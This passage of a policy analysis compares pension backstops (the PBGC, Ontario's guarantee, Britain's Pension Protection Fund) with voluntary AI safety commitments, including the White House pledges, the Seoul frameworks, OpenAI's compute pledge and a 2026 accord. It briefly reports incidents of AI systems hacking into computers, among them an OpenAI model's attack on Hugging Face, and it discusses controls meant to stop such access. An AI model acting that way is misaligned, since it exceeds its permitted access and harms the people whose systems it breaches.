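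The timing of the decline somewhat supports this explanation. Coverage fell sharply between 1999 and 2016, then changed little over the next decade, although the reworded question makes the two periods hard to compare. ERISA's treatment of retiree coverage did not change in either period. Medical costs rose more slowly in recent years, and KFF found that family premiums for current workers rose 28 percent between 2021 and 2026, about as much as wages. But by then many of the private employers most likely to drop retiree coverage had already done so.

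Church pensions avoid this problem because they promise the same thing as company pensions, but a diocese or a small hospital has different finances from an airline. Well-funded church plans also rarely make the news, so these failures can't show how often church plans fail. People fared worse without legal backing in both comparisons, and this pattern is somewhat more convincing because the comparisons have different weaknesses. Neither is an experiment, so they can't show how much of the difference the law caused.

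ERISA protected pensions that workers had already earned, even when employers stopped offering new ones. CNH's retirees had qualified for both pensions and health coverage under the same union contract. When the contract expired in 2004, they lost their right to the health coverage but kept their right to the pensions.

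## Which pension backstops worked, and at what cost?

A good pension backstop gets people the pensions they earned, makes sponsors more careful and puts the cost on someone who can fairly bear it. ERISA's insurance has paid most people in full but has done less to make sponsors careful. The union staff who came up with the idea would not have been surprised by that weaker effect on sponsors.

### The problems union staff foresaw in 1962

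Wooten's history describes UAW staff's doubts about their own proposal in 1962. Employers might put less into their pension funds if an insurer would make up the difference. A company might leave its old plan with the insurer and start a new one. A failing company and its union might agree on higher pensions shortly before the plan ended. Strong companies, which needed insurance least, might stay out and leave the weak ones to insure each other.

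After the PBGC took over LTV's pension plans, LTV set up replacement plans, as the staff had predicted. The Supreme Court let the PBGC return the old plans to LTV, but a company can still end its pension plan and pay into retirement accounts for individual workers instead, as United did for its pilots.

Congress limited coverage of benefit increases made in the five years before a plan ends. The PBGC guarantees none of an increase that is less than a year old. After that, it guarantees 20 percent of the increase or $20 a month, whichever is more, for each full year the increase has been in effect. Suppose a company raises a $1,000 monthly pension to $1,450, and its plan ends two and a half years later. The guarantee would cover $1,180 a month. The limit protects the insurer, but the worker may have given up a wage increase in exchange for the $270 that isn't covered.

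Congress made insurance compulsory for most private defined-benefit plans to keep strong companies in the system. A sponsor could still leave by ending a plan that had enough money to pay its promised benefits. The Congressional Research Service's *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation (PBGC)* (2026) counts 194,059 filings to end such plans from 1975 through 2024, compared with 5,144 underfunded plans that the PBGC took over. Many of those sponsors probably left for reasons unrelated to insurance, such as a merger, but each departure left fewer healthy companies to pay for the failed plans.

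It is harder to tell whether insurance caused underfunding. Bethlehem and United went years without contributing to their insured plans, but Studebaker's plan was underfunded before pension insurance existed. Researchers need to compare insured plans with uninsured ones to isolate the effect of insurance.

### Does insurance make sponsors careless?

Canada offers a good comparison between pension plans with and without insurance. Ontario created a pension guarantee in 1980, and no other province had one when *Pension Benefit Insurance and Pension Plan Portfolio Choice* (Crossley and Jametti, 2008) compared how pension funds invested across the country. The United States offers no good comparison, because Congress introduced insurance for single-employer plans everywhere at once and tightened the funding rules at the same time.

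Crossley and Jametti's data cover 1,378 private plans between 1998 and 2004, all with more than C$10 million in assets. Insured plans held 41.5 percent of their money in shares, and uninsured plans held 39.4 percent. After adjusting for plan size, the proportion of retired members, provincial growth and other differences, they estimate that insured plans' share holdings were about 2.2 percentage points higher, or about 5 percent more than those of similar uninsured plans. Insured plans also held slightly fewer bonds, though that estimate was less precise.

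The effect is small in money terms. If shares lost 30 percent of their value and other investments held steady, an insured fund of C$100 million would lose about C$660,000 more than an uninsured one. Ontario guaranteed no more than C$1,000 a month per member, so a more generous guarantee might change behavior more.

Only one province insured pensions, so something else about Ontario could explain the gap. Crossley and Jametti looked for other causes and found two differences in Ontario's pensions that might matter, but both should have made its sponsors more cautious, so the true effect may be larger than their estimate. However, they had no data from before 1980, so they could not check whether Ontario's funds already held more shares.

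They looked at investments partly because of how Ontario charged for its guarantee. From 1990, sponsors paid more if their plans were underfunded but nothing extra for holding risky assets, so a sponsor taking advantage of the guarantee would be more likely to do it through risky investments than through underfunding. An earlier study by Nielson and Chan found that Ontario plans held fewer assets per member than plans elsewhere. That is consistent with insurance encouraging underfunding, but Nielson and Chan had no data on what the plans owed, so they could not establish that the plans were underfunded.

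Rauh found that weak American sponsors with poorly funded plans invested more cautiously than strong ones, which seems to point the other way. But all the sponsors in that comparison had insurance, so it cannot show whether insurance made all of them take more risk than they otherwise would have. A guarantee could move every fund a little toward shares while fear of bankruptcy moved the weakest back toward bonds.

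*Risk shifting in pension investment* argues that a sponsor gains from gambling only if it is in financial distress and its plan is severely underfunded. The study's results are consistent with gambling by such sponsors. It found less gambling in Britain, where the price of pension insurance depended on risk. However, Li, Yao and Ying (2024) point out that American pension funds were already investing aggressively in the 1950s and 1960s, before the PBGC existed.

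Together, these studies suggest that insurance makes pension investment somewhat riskier but isn't the main reason funds take risks. They provide less evidence about contributions and benefit increases, which caused more of the damage at Bethlehem and United.

### What the PBGC pays

In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, the PBGC paid more than $6.4 billion to 926,000 people whose single-employer plans had failed, according to its *2025 annual report*. Another 428,000 people are due to receive PBGC pensions when they retire.

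Most of these pensions are small, with a median payment of $293 a month in 2024. Few people come near the legal maximum. For plans that end in 2026, that maximum is $93,477 a year for someone who starts collecting at 65 and $60,760 for someone who starts at 60.

In 2019 the PBGC published a study of 500 plans, with 1.14 million members, that it had taken over between 1988 and 2012. The Congressional Research Service reports that 84 percent of the members received everything they had earned. The other 187,000 lost an average of 24 percent of their pensions. Nearly half of them lost less than a tenth, but about one in twenty lost half or more.

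Ten large plans at airlines, steelmakers and the car-parts company Delphi account for most of the losses. About 42 percent of their members had their pensions cut, compared with 7 percent in the other 490 plans. Early retirement was a common reason for the cuts. The PBGC will not pay more per month than a worker would have received by retiring at the plan's normal age, and steelmakers in particular had promised supplements to people who left earlier.

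Retirees also wait an average of 4.4 years for the PBGC to determine their exact benefit, and they receive estimated payments in the meantime. In 2025, 91 percent of its estimates came within 10 percent of the final amount, short of its 95 percent target. Even so, Studebaker's vested workers had no backstop to pay the rest of their pensions.

### From deficit to surplus

For much of its history, the PBGC did not have enough money to pay for all the pensions it had taken on. Its single-employer program was in deficit every year from 2002 through 2017. The PBGC could keep sending checks because those pensions were due over decades. It now has a large surplus.

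| Fiscal year | Single-employer surplus or deficit | Annual premium per member | Extra premium per $1,000 of underfunding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | +$9.7 billion | $19 | $9 |
| 2012 | −$29.1 billion | $35 | $9 |
| 2017 | −$10.9 billion | $69 | $34 |
| 2018 | +$2.4 billion | $74 | $38 |
| 2021 | +$30.9 billion | $86 | $46 |
| 2025 | +$62.2 billion | $106 | $52 |

Higher premiums were part of the reason the PBGC's finances improved. A plan with 1,000 members and a $5 million shortfall owed $80,000 in premiums in 2012 and $366,000 in 2025. Investment returns also helped, and fewer plans failed. The PBGC assumed responsibility for 193 plans in 2009 and 13 in 2024. Its finances improved even in 2022, when its assets fell by $26 billion, because its liabilities fell by $32 billion as interest rates rose.

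Sponsors that kept their plans and workers whose benefits exceeded the limits paid for this recovery, not taxpayers. The extra premium depends on how underfunded a plan is, not on how likely its sponsor is to fail, so financially healthy sponsors subsidize weak ones.

ERISA requires the PBGC to keep premiums as low as its obligations allow. The agency's surplus equals 69 percent of its liabilities, which suggests that it now collects too much. The National Institute on Retirement Security, a research group, wants Congress to lower premiums so that more employers will offer pensions (NIRS (2024)). Federal budget rules make this harder because they treat premiums as negative spending, so a cut would count as new spending. Caution is also reasonable, since the surplus of 2000 had become a deficit by 2002. But the program stayed in surplus in the PBGC's latest stress test, which assumed a large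 fall in share prices and many more bankruptcies.

### Why the multiemployer program needed a rescue

The PBGC runs a separate program for multiemployer plans, the shared funds that unions negotiate with many companies in one trade. Sharing a fund lets truck drivers or construction workers change employers without losing their pensions. It also makes each company partly responsible for the pensions of the other companies' workers.

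Suppose ten equal companies share a pension plan that is $100 million short, so each is responsible for $10 million. If four go bankrupt and pay nothing, the other six are responsible for almost $17 million each, which gives them a reason to leave before another company fails. Since 1980, a departing company has had to pay a share of the shortfall, but a bankrupt one can rarely pay much. A strong company may decide to pay and leave. In 2007, UPS paid $6.1 billion to leave Central States, a large Teamsters union plan that had lost many of its other employers after Congress deregulated trucking.

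The insurance was too small for such plans. Premiums started at 50 cents a year per member, and even in 2026 they are only $40, with no extra charge for underfunding. The benefits are correspondingly low. For each year of service, the PBGC guarantees the first $11 of a member's monthly pension and three-quarters of the next $33. Someone with 30 years of service can receive at most

30 × ($11 + 0.75 × $33) = $1,072.50 a month,

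or $12,870 a year. That is about a seventh of the maximum for a 65-year-old in a single-employer plan, and it doesn't rise with wages.

By 2019 the program had $2.9 billion in assets and $68 billion in liabilities. It paid out only $160 million that year, but several large plans were heading for insolvency, and the PBGC expected its own fund to run out in about 2026. Most members of insolvent plans would then have received less than $2,000 a year (Legis1).

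Congress had tried a cheaper remedy in 2014, when it let the trustees of the most troubled plans cut pensions that people had already earned, including those of many retirees. This broke with a central rule of ERISA, though modest early cuts could have left members with more than the insurer's limit allowed. Central States applied to make cuts, but the Treasury rejected the application in 2016, partly because it did not believe the cuts would keep the fund solvent.

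Congress gave the plans public money in 2021 through the American Rescue Plan Act. An eligible plan receives a lump sum meant to cover its members' full benefits through 2051 and does not have to repay it. The plan also restores earlier benefit cuts. Central States received nearly $36 billion. By May 2026 the PBGC had approved about $77.9 billion for 161 plans with 1.8 million members, or roughly $43,000 per member. A Milliman (2026) summary of the agency's reports puts the expected total at about $79.1 billion.

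The rescue succeeded in getting people paid. The Department of Labor calculated that 1.2 million members of the plans approved by October 2024 would otherwise have lost an average of 41 percent of their benefits. In June 2026, multiemployer plans together held 106 percent of what they owed, according to Milliman, though good investment returns also contributed.

The cost fell on taxpayers, most of whom had no connection to these plans. Some of the money also went to plans that had counted dead people among their members. In PBGC Office of Inspector General's *Follow up to Recommendation Regarding Projected Benefit Payments* (2025), the inspector general reports that a review of 64 plans led the PBGC to order repayment of $262 million. (The PBGC's annual report puts the repayments from this review at $119.5 million.)

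The final cost could still rise by about $6 billion, because a federal appeals court ruled in April 2025 that the PBGC could not exclude plans just for having already terminated (BenefitsPRO, 2025). The Supreme Court declined to review the ruling (Mealey's, *PBGC, Terminated Multiemployer Plan Reach Agreement On SFA Application*, 2026). Law360's *PBGC Accused Of Mismanaging Pension Bailout Program* reports that 22 terminated plans accuse the agency of blocking $450 million by leaving them on an indefinite waiting list.

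It is too early to know how the rescue will affect behavior. Employers and unions negotiating future pensions now know that Congress paid in full for the last round of failures, but waited until the insurer was within a few years of running out of money.

### Britain after Maxwell

Britain built its pension backstop later and under different pressures. After the newspaper owner Robert Maxwell died in November 1991, investigators discovered that more than £400 million was missing from his companies' pension funds. Maxwell had used the funds' money and shares to support his failing businesses. The funds were legally separate trusts, but Maxwell controlled the people who managed them. A £276 million settlement in 1995, paid largely by banks and accountants that had dealt with the Maxwell companies, restored much of the money.

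Parliament passed the Pensions Act 1995 in response. The Act gave members the right to nominate a third of a plan's trustees, although employers could propose other arrangements, and it set up a compensation scheme for theft. Fraud still occurs, and the scheme's successor has paid more than £100 million to over 2,700 victims, according to Actuarial Post's *PPF Annual Report 2025/26 shows delivery progress*.

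The Act also introduced a minimum funding requirement, which proved weak. It valued younger workers' pensions on the assumption that the fund would earn good returns from shares for years. But when a sponsor failed, the trustees had to buy pensions from an insurance company immediately, at a much higher price. A plan could therefore meet the requirement and still be unable to pay. Retirees had first claim on the money, as at Studebaker, so when the steelmaker Allied Steel and Wire collapsed in 2002, people with decades of service who had not yet retired learned they might lose most of their pensions.

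Even a solvent company could end its plan and owe only the amount set by the weak requirement. The government changed this in June 2003 by making such companies pay the full cost of buying the promised pensions. More than 100,000 people had already lost benefits in failed plans, and the government later used public money to bring most of them up to about 90 percent of what they had earned.

The Pensions Act 2004 created an insurer, the Pension Protection Fund, and a stronger Pensions Regulator. The insurer pays the full starting pension to people who had reached retirement age when their employer failed and 90 percent to those who had not. The regulator can order people and companies connected with an employer to pay if they helped it avoid its pension debts. If an employer is too weak to support its pension plan, the regulator can require related companies to support the plan.

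### Pursuing the owners of BHS and Carillion

The collapse of BHS, a department store chain, tested the power to pursue owners. The retail billionaire Philip Green bought BHS in 2000, when its pension plans had a small surplus. Between 2002 and 2004, BHS paid more than £400 million in dividends, mostly to the Green family. In 2015 Green sold it for £1 to a group led by Dominic Chappell, who had been bankrupt and had no experience running a large retailer. BHS collapsed in April 2016. Eleven thousand people lost their jobs, and the pension plans were about £571 million short of what it would have cost to secure their members' full pensions.

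The regulator began formal proceedings against Green and others that November. In February 2017, Green agreed to pay up to £363 million. The money funded a new plan in which members' pensions started at the amount BHS had promised but had smaller increases later. The regulator also ordered Chappell to pay about £9.5 million.

This was a far better result than the members could have expected from a bankrupt retailer, and it took less than a year. But the regulator was pursuing a wealthy former owner who was already under heavy pressure from Parliament and the newspapers. The regulator had also failed to prevent the sale. Companies could ask it in advance whether a deal would expose them to such claims, but the law did not require them to.

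Carillion, a construction company with many government contracts, had no such owner. Its shares traded on the stock market, so its dividends had gone to thousands of investors. It collapsed in January 2018 with £29 million in cash and a pension shortfall of around £2.6 billion. Two parliamentary committees found that from 2012 through 2016 it had paid £217 million more in dividends than its operations brought in. Its pension trustees had asked for larger contributions, and managers had resisted.

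The regulator could have forced the company to pay more while it still had money. The committees found that the regulator threatened to do so seven times but never did. By 2018 the regulator had little left to collect, and the Pension Protection Fund faced a loss of about £800 million. Parliament has since made it a crime to put earned pensions at risk deliberately or recklessly without a reasonable excuse, with a maximum sentence of seven years in prison.

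The fund is in good financial health. At the end of March 2026 it had £31.5 billion in assets and 284,742 members, and it had paid £1.2 billion over the previous year, according to the PPF's *Sustainability Report 2025/26*. It collected a levy from the plans it protects for its first 20 years, but it charged conventional plans nothing in 2025/26 and will charge them nothing in 2026/27.

Its older members helped to pay for this, because the fund has not raised the part of a pension earned before April 1997 to keep up with prices. After 20 years of 3 percent inflation, a £10,000 pension with no increases would buy only what about £5,500 bought at the start. A 2026 law allows increases on that part for eligible members from January 2027, but does not make up for the increases they missed.

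### Did the rules discourage employers from offering pensions?

The most serious objection to these protections is that they made employers stop promising pensions. Vesting rules and insurance don't help a worker whose employer never offers one. In 1975, about 27 percent of American private-sector workers were in a single-employer defined-benefit plan. By 2023, only about 5 percent were, according to GAO's *Retirement Plans* (November 2026).

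ERISA gave employers several reasons to stop offering defined-benefit pensions. They had to pay premiums and make up losses faster, and they could no longer count on ending a plan without covering its shortfall. Congress also made it expensive to recover a surplus. An employer that ends an overfunded plan usually pays a 50 percent excise tax on the money it takes back, or 20 percent if it shares some of the surplus with workers or sets up a suitable replacement plan. It also owes income tax. After the 50 percent excise tax and the 21 percent federal corporate tax, an employer recovering $10 million would keep about $2.9 million. Employers therefore bear most of the losses on plan investments but keep little of the gains.

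But employers had other reasons to stop offering pensions. Retirees were living longer, which made each promise more expensive. A 1978 tax law led to the 401(k), which let employers contribute to a worker's retirement account without guaranteeing how much the worker would receive. The experts GAO consulted cited rising costs, unpredictable contributions and changes in the labor market, including the decline of unions, which had demanded pensions.

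Jobs were also moving to the kinds of companies that had rarely offered pensions. In 1992 the economists Alan Gustman and Thomas Steinmeier estimated that at least half of the shift away from defined-benefit plans between 1977 and 1985 came from changes in the industry, size and union status of employers. If so, pension law could explain at most half of the shift in those years.

*Investment Policies and Risk Sharing by Corporate Pensions* (2024) explains the switch to individual accounts without relying on regulation. In its model, an employer that switches transfers more investment risk to its workers and spends less on funding pensions, which would be attractive under almost any law.

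Employers also cut retiree health coverage, which isn't subject to ERISA's vesting and funding rules. The comparison with pensions is rough, but it shows that employers were willing to abandon expensive retirement promises without pressure from those rules. State and local governments are exempt from ERISA, however, and most still offer defined-benefit pensions. That is what one would expect if the law had driven private employers away from these pensions, though stronger unions and a lack of competitors may explain it instead, as with health coverage.

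The share of Britain's private defined-benefit plans open to new members fell from 43 percent in 2006 to about 10 percent by the early 2020s. This happened after Britain tightened its pension rules, but people were also living longer and interest rates were falling, so the British case doesn't settle whether the rules caused the decline.

The rules probably sped up the decline, especially once they tied contributions more closely to market prices, but they are unlikely to have caused most of it. The 27 percent figure also makes the old system look better than it was. Some of those workers would never have vested under pre-ERISA rules, and others would have been relying on funds that could not pay them. Some employers that stopped offering pensions could not safely have promised them in the first place. Others could have kept their plans, and their younger workers now have to manage investment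 losses and the risk of outliving their savings.

Employers could make smaller promises instead of none. GAO describes plans that split the risk between employers and workers, for example by allowing limited benefit changes when costs rise. It recommends that the PBGC do more to tell employers about them. These plans offer less certainty than a traditional pension, but workers would know in advance which part of the promise could change.

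### Ranking the backstops

Devices that prevent a broken promise differ from those that compensate people afterwards, and the best device for one purpose can be poor at the other. For prevention, the record supports this order:

1. **Vesting and the ban on taking back earned benefits.** These cost little to enforce and stop a solvent employer from simply changing its mind. CNH's retirees kept their pensions for this reason. The protection fails when there is no money, and Congress itself suspended it for some multiemployer plans in 2014.
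2. **Money in a trust that the sponsor does not control.** A company cannot withhold what it has already paid, so even United's neglected plans still held a good part of what they owed. This device would rank first if legislators had kept the funding rules strict and the measurements honest.
3. **Claims on owners.** Making a whole corporate group liable removes the profit from abandoning a plan. It works best against a rich parent or former owner, and hardly at all against scattered shareholders.
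4. **Limits on new promises by underfunded plans.** These were weak for most of ERISA's history, and an inflated funding ratio can defeat them.
5. **Disclosure and regulatory discretion.** Reports can mislead, as Bethlehem's did, and a regulator may hesitate to use its powers against a struggling employer, as at Carillion.

Insurance does not belong on that list. It does nothing by itself to keep a sponsor solvent, and the Ontario evidence suggests that it makes sponsors slightly less careful. For compensation, the order is different:

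1. **Insurance with adequate premiums.** It pays without a lawsuit and does not depend on finding a solvent defendant. At United, it covered most of the shortfall. The multiemployer program shows what happens when premiums are too low for the risk.
2. **Claims on owners.** BHS shows how much these can recover when somebody connected with the sponsor is rich. The PBGC's low recoveries from bankrupt sponsors are a better guide to what happens when nobody is.
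3. **Public rescue.** The 2021 rescue treated its recipients more generously than insurance would have, but nobody can rely on one in advance. The political strength of the people affected matters too much, and the cost falls on people who had no part in the promise.
4. **Lawsuits after the failure.** These are slow, and a verdict is worth little if the defendants cannot pay, which is the risk the St. Clare's retirees still face.

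## What have AI companies promised, and how much have they kept?

Since 2023, AI companies have made three sets of safety promises in agreements with governments, and twelve developers have published their own safety frameworks. None of these promises has the vesting rules, trust fund or insurer that did so much to protect pensions. The companies have mostly decided for themselves how to keep their promises and how much to tell the public.

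| Promise | Who made it | Main content | Penalty for breaking it | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 15 companies, then Apple in 2024 | Eight commitments on testing, security and public trust | None | Nobody in particular |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies at first | Publish a safety framework by February 2025 | None | Anyone can see whether a framework exists |
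| Safety frameworks, from 2023 | Twelve developers | Test for dangerous capabilities and apply matching safeguards | None in the frameworks, though some state and EU laws now apply | Mostly the developer |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) | Internal controls, a safety team, an outside auditor and a board committee | None | An auditor that the company hires |

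### The eight White House commitments

On July 21, 2023, the Biden administration announced commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They agreed to:

1. have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find dangers, a practice known as red-teaming;
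2. share information about risks with governments and each other;
3. protect the weights of unreleased models from theft;
4. reward outsiders who report security flaws;
5. help people recognize AI-generated sound and images;
6. report publicly on what their models can and cannot do;
7. study risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

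The companies intended to keep these commitments until regulations covering substantially the same issues took effect, according to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023). President Trump later revoked Biden's executive order on AI, but the commitments stayed in place.

Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, found the July announcement notable for explicitly targeting frontier models. However, it left out models that only equalled the best available. The September version partly closed that loophole by covering any model more powerful than the company's previous best. But it also recognized that companies have different responsibilities depending on their role in developing AI (White House, *Voluntary AI Commitments*, 2023), which is sensible but makes it harder to say what any one company is responsible for.

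The companies also had to change little at first to meet the commitments. Slaughter and May's *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies*, a law firm's commentary, notes that the companies already red-teamed their models and had not agreed on what the testing would involve or who would do it. O'Brien and Miller reported at the time that some of the commitments called for outside oversight but did not settle who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

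### How much the companies could show

The most detailed test of the 2023 commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Jennifer Wang and three colleagues. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using wording taken directly from the White House text. For the commitment on societal risks, for example, they checked separately whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children.

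They then looked for evidence that each of the 16 companies had met each indicator, making 480 judgments in all. They used only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks, news reports and outside analysis. A company scored one point on an indicator if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and zero otherwise.

The average score was 53 percent, or about 16 of 30 indicators. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent (25 indicators), and Apple lowest, at 13 percent (4 indicators). The six highest scorers each got at least 60 percent, and all were members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group. Companies that had signed earlier also tended to score higher.

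Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, averaging 17 percent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia. The other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) together earned about 8 of the 48 points available to all 16.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, so a company that kept a promise without telling the public got the same zero as one that ignored it. Only the sixth commitment required public reporting. Describing how a developer guards its model weights could help a thief, so developers have a good reason not to do it. The true record on security is therefore probably better than 17 percent. Some zeros also went to companies that mostly don't develop models and so had few weights to guard.

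Other features of the method could make the companies look better than they were. A company can earn the point for "advances AI safety research" by publishing a modest amount of it, and that point counts as much as one for protecting its most valuable model. The scores also can't establish whether the promises changed what companies did, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge is unclear. They recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would count as success and require a public progress report, perhaps after six months.

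### Seoul and the safety frameworks

In May 2024, 16 companies, including France's Mistral and China's Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul and promised to have safety frameworks by February 2025 (EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry*). Each signatory agreed to define what level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below that level.

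Governments had therefore obtained a commitment to pause from most of the leading developers, but each company would choose its own threshold. A company that reached its threshold could keep its word either by pausing or by deciding the threshold was wrong and changing it.

The promise to publish was easier to check. Many signatories now have frameworks, with much in common. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the nonprofit evaluator METR, lists shared elements such as timetables for testing models, internal and external oversight, and procedures for updating the policy. It also finds substantial differences. Nvidia's and Cohere's frameworks, for instance, emphasize risks in particular fields of use instead of focusing only on catastrophes.

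Mistral and Z.ai missed the deadline by more than a year without paying a penalty. Both still had no published framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

### The July 2026 review

WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), a July report carried by NPR's Illinois station, covers that index. For the index, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026. It used published documents, news reports, test results and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas covering 37 indicators. Each expert graded the areas they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades.

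| Company | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework | Findings about its framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | The most detailed, but a pause now depends partly on competitors |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | Leaders can overrule the safety advisory group, and requirements may change with rivals' behavior |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | Earlier pause commitments effectively void; unclear who can halt a release |
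| Meta | D+ | C− | Pause commitments weakened; thresholds undisclosed |
| Z.ai | D− | D− | No published framework |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | No published framework |
| xAI | F | D | Nothing connects crossing a threshold to a decision about release |
| DeepSeek | F | F | No published framework |
| Mistral | F | F | No published framework |

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all signed the Seoul commitments. By mid-2026, all four had weakened or dropped a promise to pause unilaterally, and one reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board." These four companies also got the highest overall grades. Counting retreats alone would make Mistral look more reliable than Anthropic, because a company with no framework has no pause commitment to weaken.

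The same four companies had also banned military uses of their models. Between 2024 and 2026 they reversed those bans and sought defense work, though Anthropic kept limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

The review found progress on outside testing, the first of the 2023 commitments. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had established arrangements with external testers, and reviewers considered OpenAI's risk assessment the broadest. But almost no company had a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations, and some testers took payment from the developers they assessed. OpenAI disclosed that external testing was finished only after broad use inside the company. A promise to test before public release permits this, but the risks of early internal use then go largely unexamined.

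OpenAI can score 83 percent in one study and a C in the other because the studies measure different things. Wang and colleagues looked for public evidence that a company had done something, while the index's reviewers judged whether it had done enough, so neither result is the percentage of promises kept.

The grades also depend on who gave them, and a different panel might well have given higher ones. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that its panel includes prominent researchers and advocates with significant concerns about advanced AI. Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes companies that release their models' weights and let customers add whatever safety controls they need. The findings about pause commitments depend less on the reviewers'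 opinions, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a framework.

### OpenAI's promised fifth of its computing power

Most safety promises concern procedures, but on July 5, 2023, OpenAI promised computing power. It announced a new team, Superalignment, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves, and said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. AI developers compete more fiercely for computing power than for anything else, so this was potentially one of the most expensive safety promises any of them had made.

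The team lasted less than a year. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute." Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power and that the team had never come close to receiving 20 percent.

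A group of US senators asked OpenAI that summer whether it would honor the pledge. The company replied that it had committed at least 20 percent of its computing resources to safety over several years, and that it had always meant these for work across the company, not for one team. The original announcement partly supports that reply, because it said OpenAI expected many teams to contribute. But it described the purpose as aligning superintelligent systems, which is much narrower than safety. Work to stop a current chatbot from giving dangerous advice could count toward the pledge OpenAI described to the senators, but not toward the one it first announced.

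The size of the promise is also unclear. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023 and had 500,000 two years later. A fifth of the computing power secured "to date" would be 20,000 chips, or 4 percent of the later total. A fifth of all its computing resources at that point would be 100,000 chips. The original sentence could also mean 20,000 chips spread over four years, at 5,000 a year.

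OpenAI's reply to the senators did not break down its computing use, so outsiders could not tell which version of its promise it was following or whether it had met either. If Fortune's sources were right, the company gave the team fewer resources than its announcement had led people to expect, though it may still have spent a great deal on safety elsewhere. Members of a pension fund can at least dispute the figures for its assets and debts, even though those figures can be misleading, as Bethlehem Steel's were.

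### The September 2026 accord

In September 2026, six companies signed the newest government-brokered promise, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities," with Trump. It followed several incidents in which AI systems hacked into computers, including an OpenAI model's attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign this one.

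Each company made four commitments:

- It will adopt controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that stop them from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems.
- It will give people inside the company enough authority to make those controls work.
- It will have an independent external auditor assess the controls.
- It will set up an independent committee of its board to review the results.

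Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties, so a company's main reason to comply is its reputation. Trump also said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Rivals have the expertise to notice each other's lapses, but each company benefits if the common standard stays low, so they may not be eager to enforce a strict one.

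Rugaber and colleagues report that the companies were already taking some of the promised steps in some form, or had promised them before. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told reporters that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Londono's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026) calls the accord in many ways a positive step toward self-regulation, but notes that it left other questions unanswered. The signatories acknowledged that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

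Trump created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to oversee this work, but it has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). In October it told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The government also has powers outside the accord. The Future of Life Institute notes that in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to order the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release.

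The September accord had no deadlines. On December 3, after the companies met with the task force, the White House published some (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee.

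These dates make the accord much easier to check, but they cover only the first steps. The deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before the one for the minimum standards, which the companies will write themselves. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company follows its own rules even if those rules are weak. The accord also sets no deadline for finishing the audits, and the pledges remain voluntary.

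### Which promises companies keep

AI companies have most consistently kept promises that demanded little of them. They readily committed to red-teaming they already did, and many published a framework when that required only staff time and some candor. They retreated from promises to pause, which could lose them customers, and OpenAI's promise of scarce computing power led to a dispute within a year. There are exceptions, however. Mistral and Z.ai failed to publish even a framework, while several developers have kept paying for external tests.

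Outside checking is probably the next most important feature, though the evidence for it is weaker. The public can see whether a company has a framework, and Mistral and Z.ai have received lower published grades for lacking one. Nobody outside OpenAI could see how it divided its computing power. However, researchers can confirm that a company kept a promise only when they can see the results, so promises that nobody can check, such as those about securing model weights, may be kept more often than they appear to be.

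Precision helps mainly by making a promise possible to check. It is easy to tell whether a company kept a promise to "publish a framework by February 2025", but almost anything could count as keeping a promise to "empower trust and safety teams". A promised percentage can't be checked if nobody knows what it is a percentage of. A deadline shows when a company is late, but it did not make Mistral or Z.ai publish a framework.

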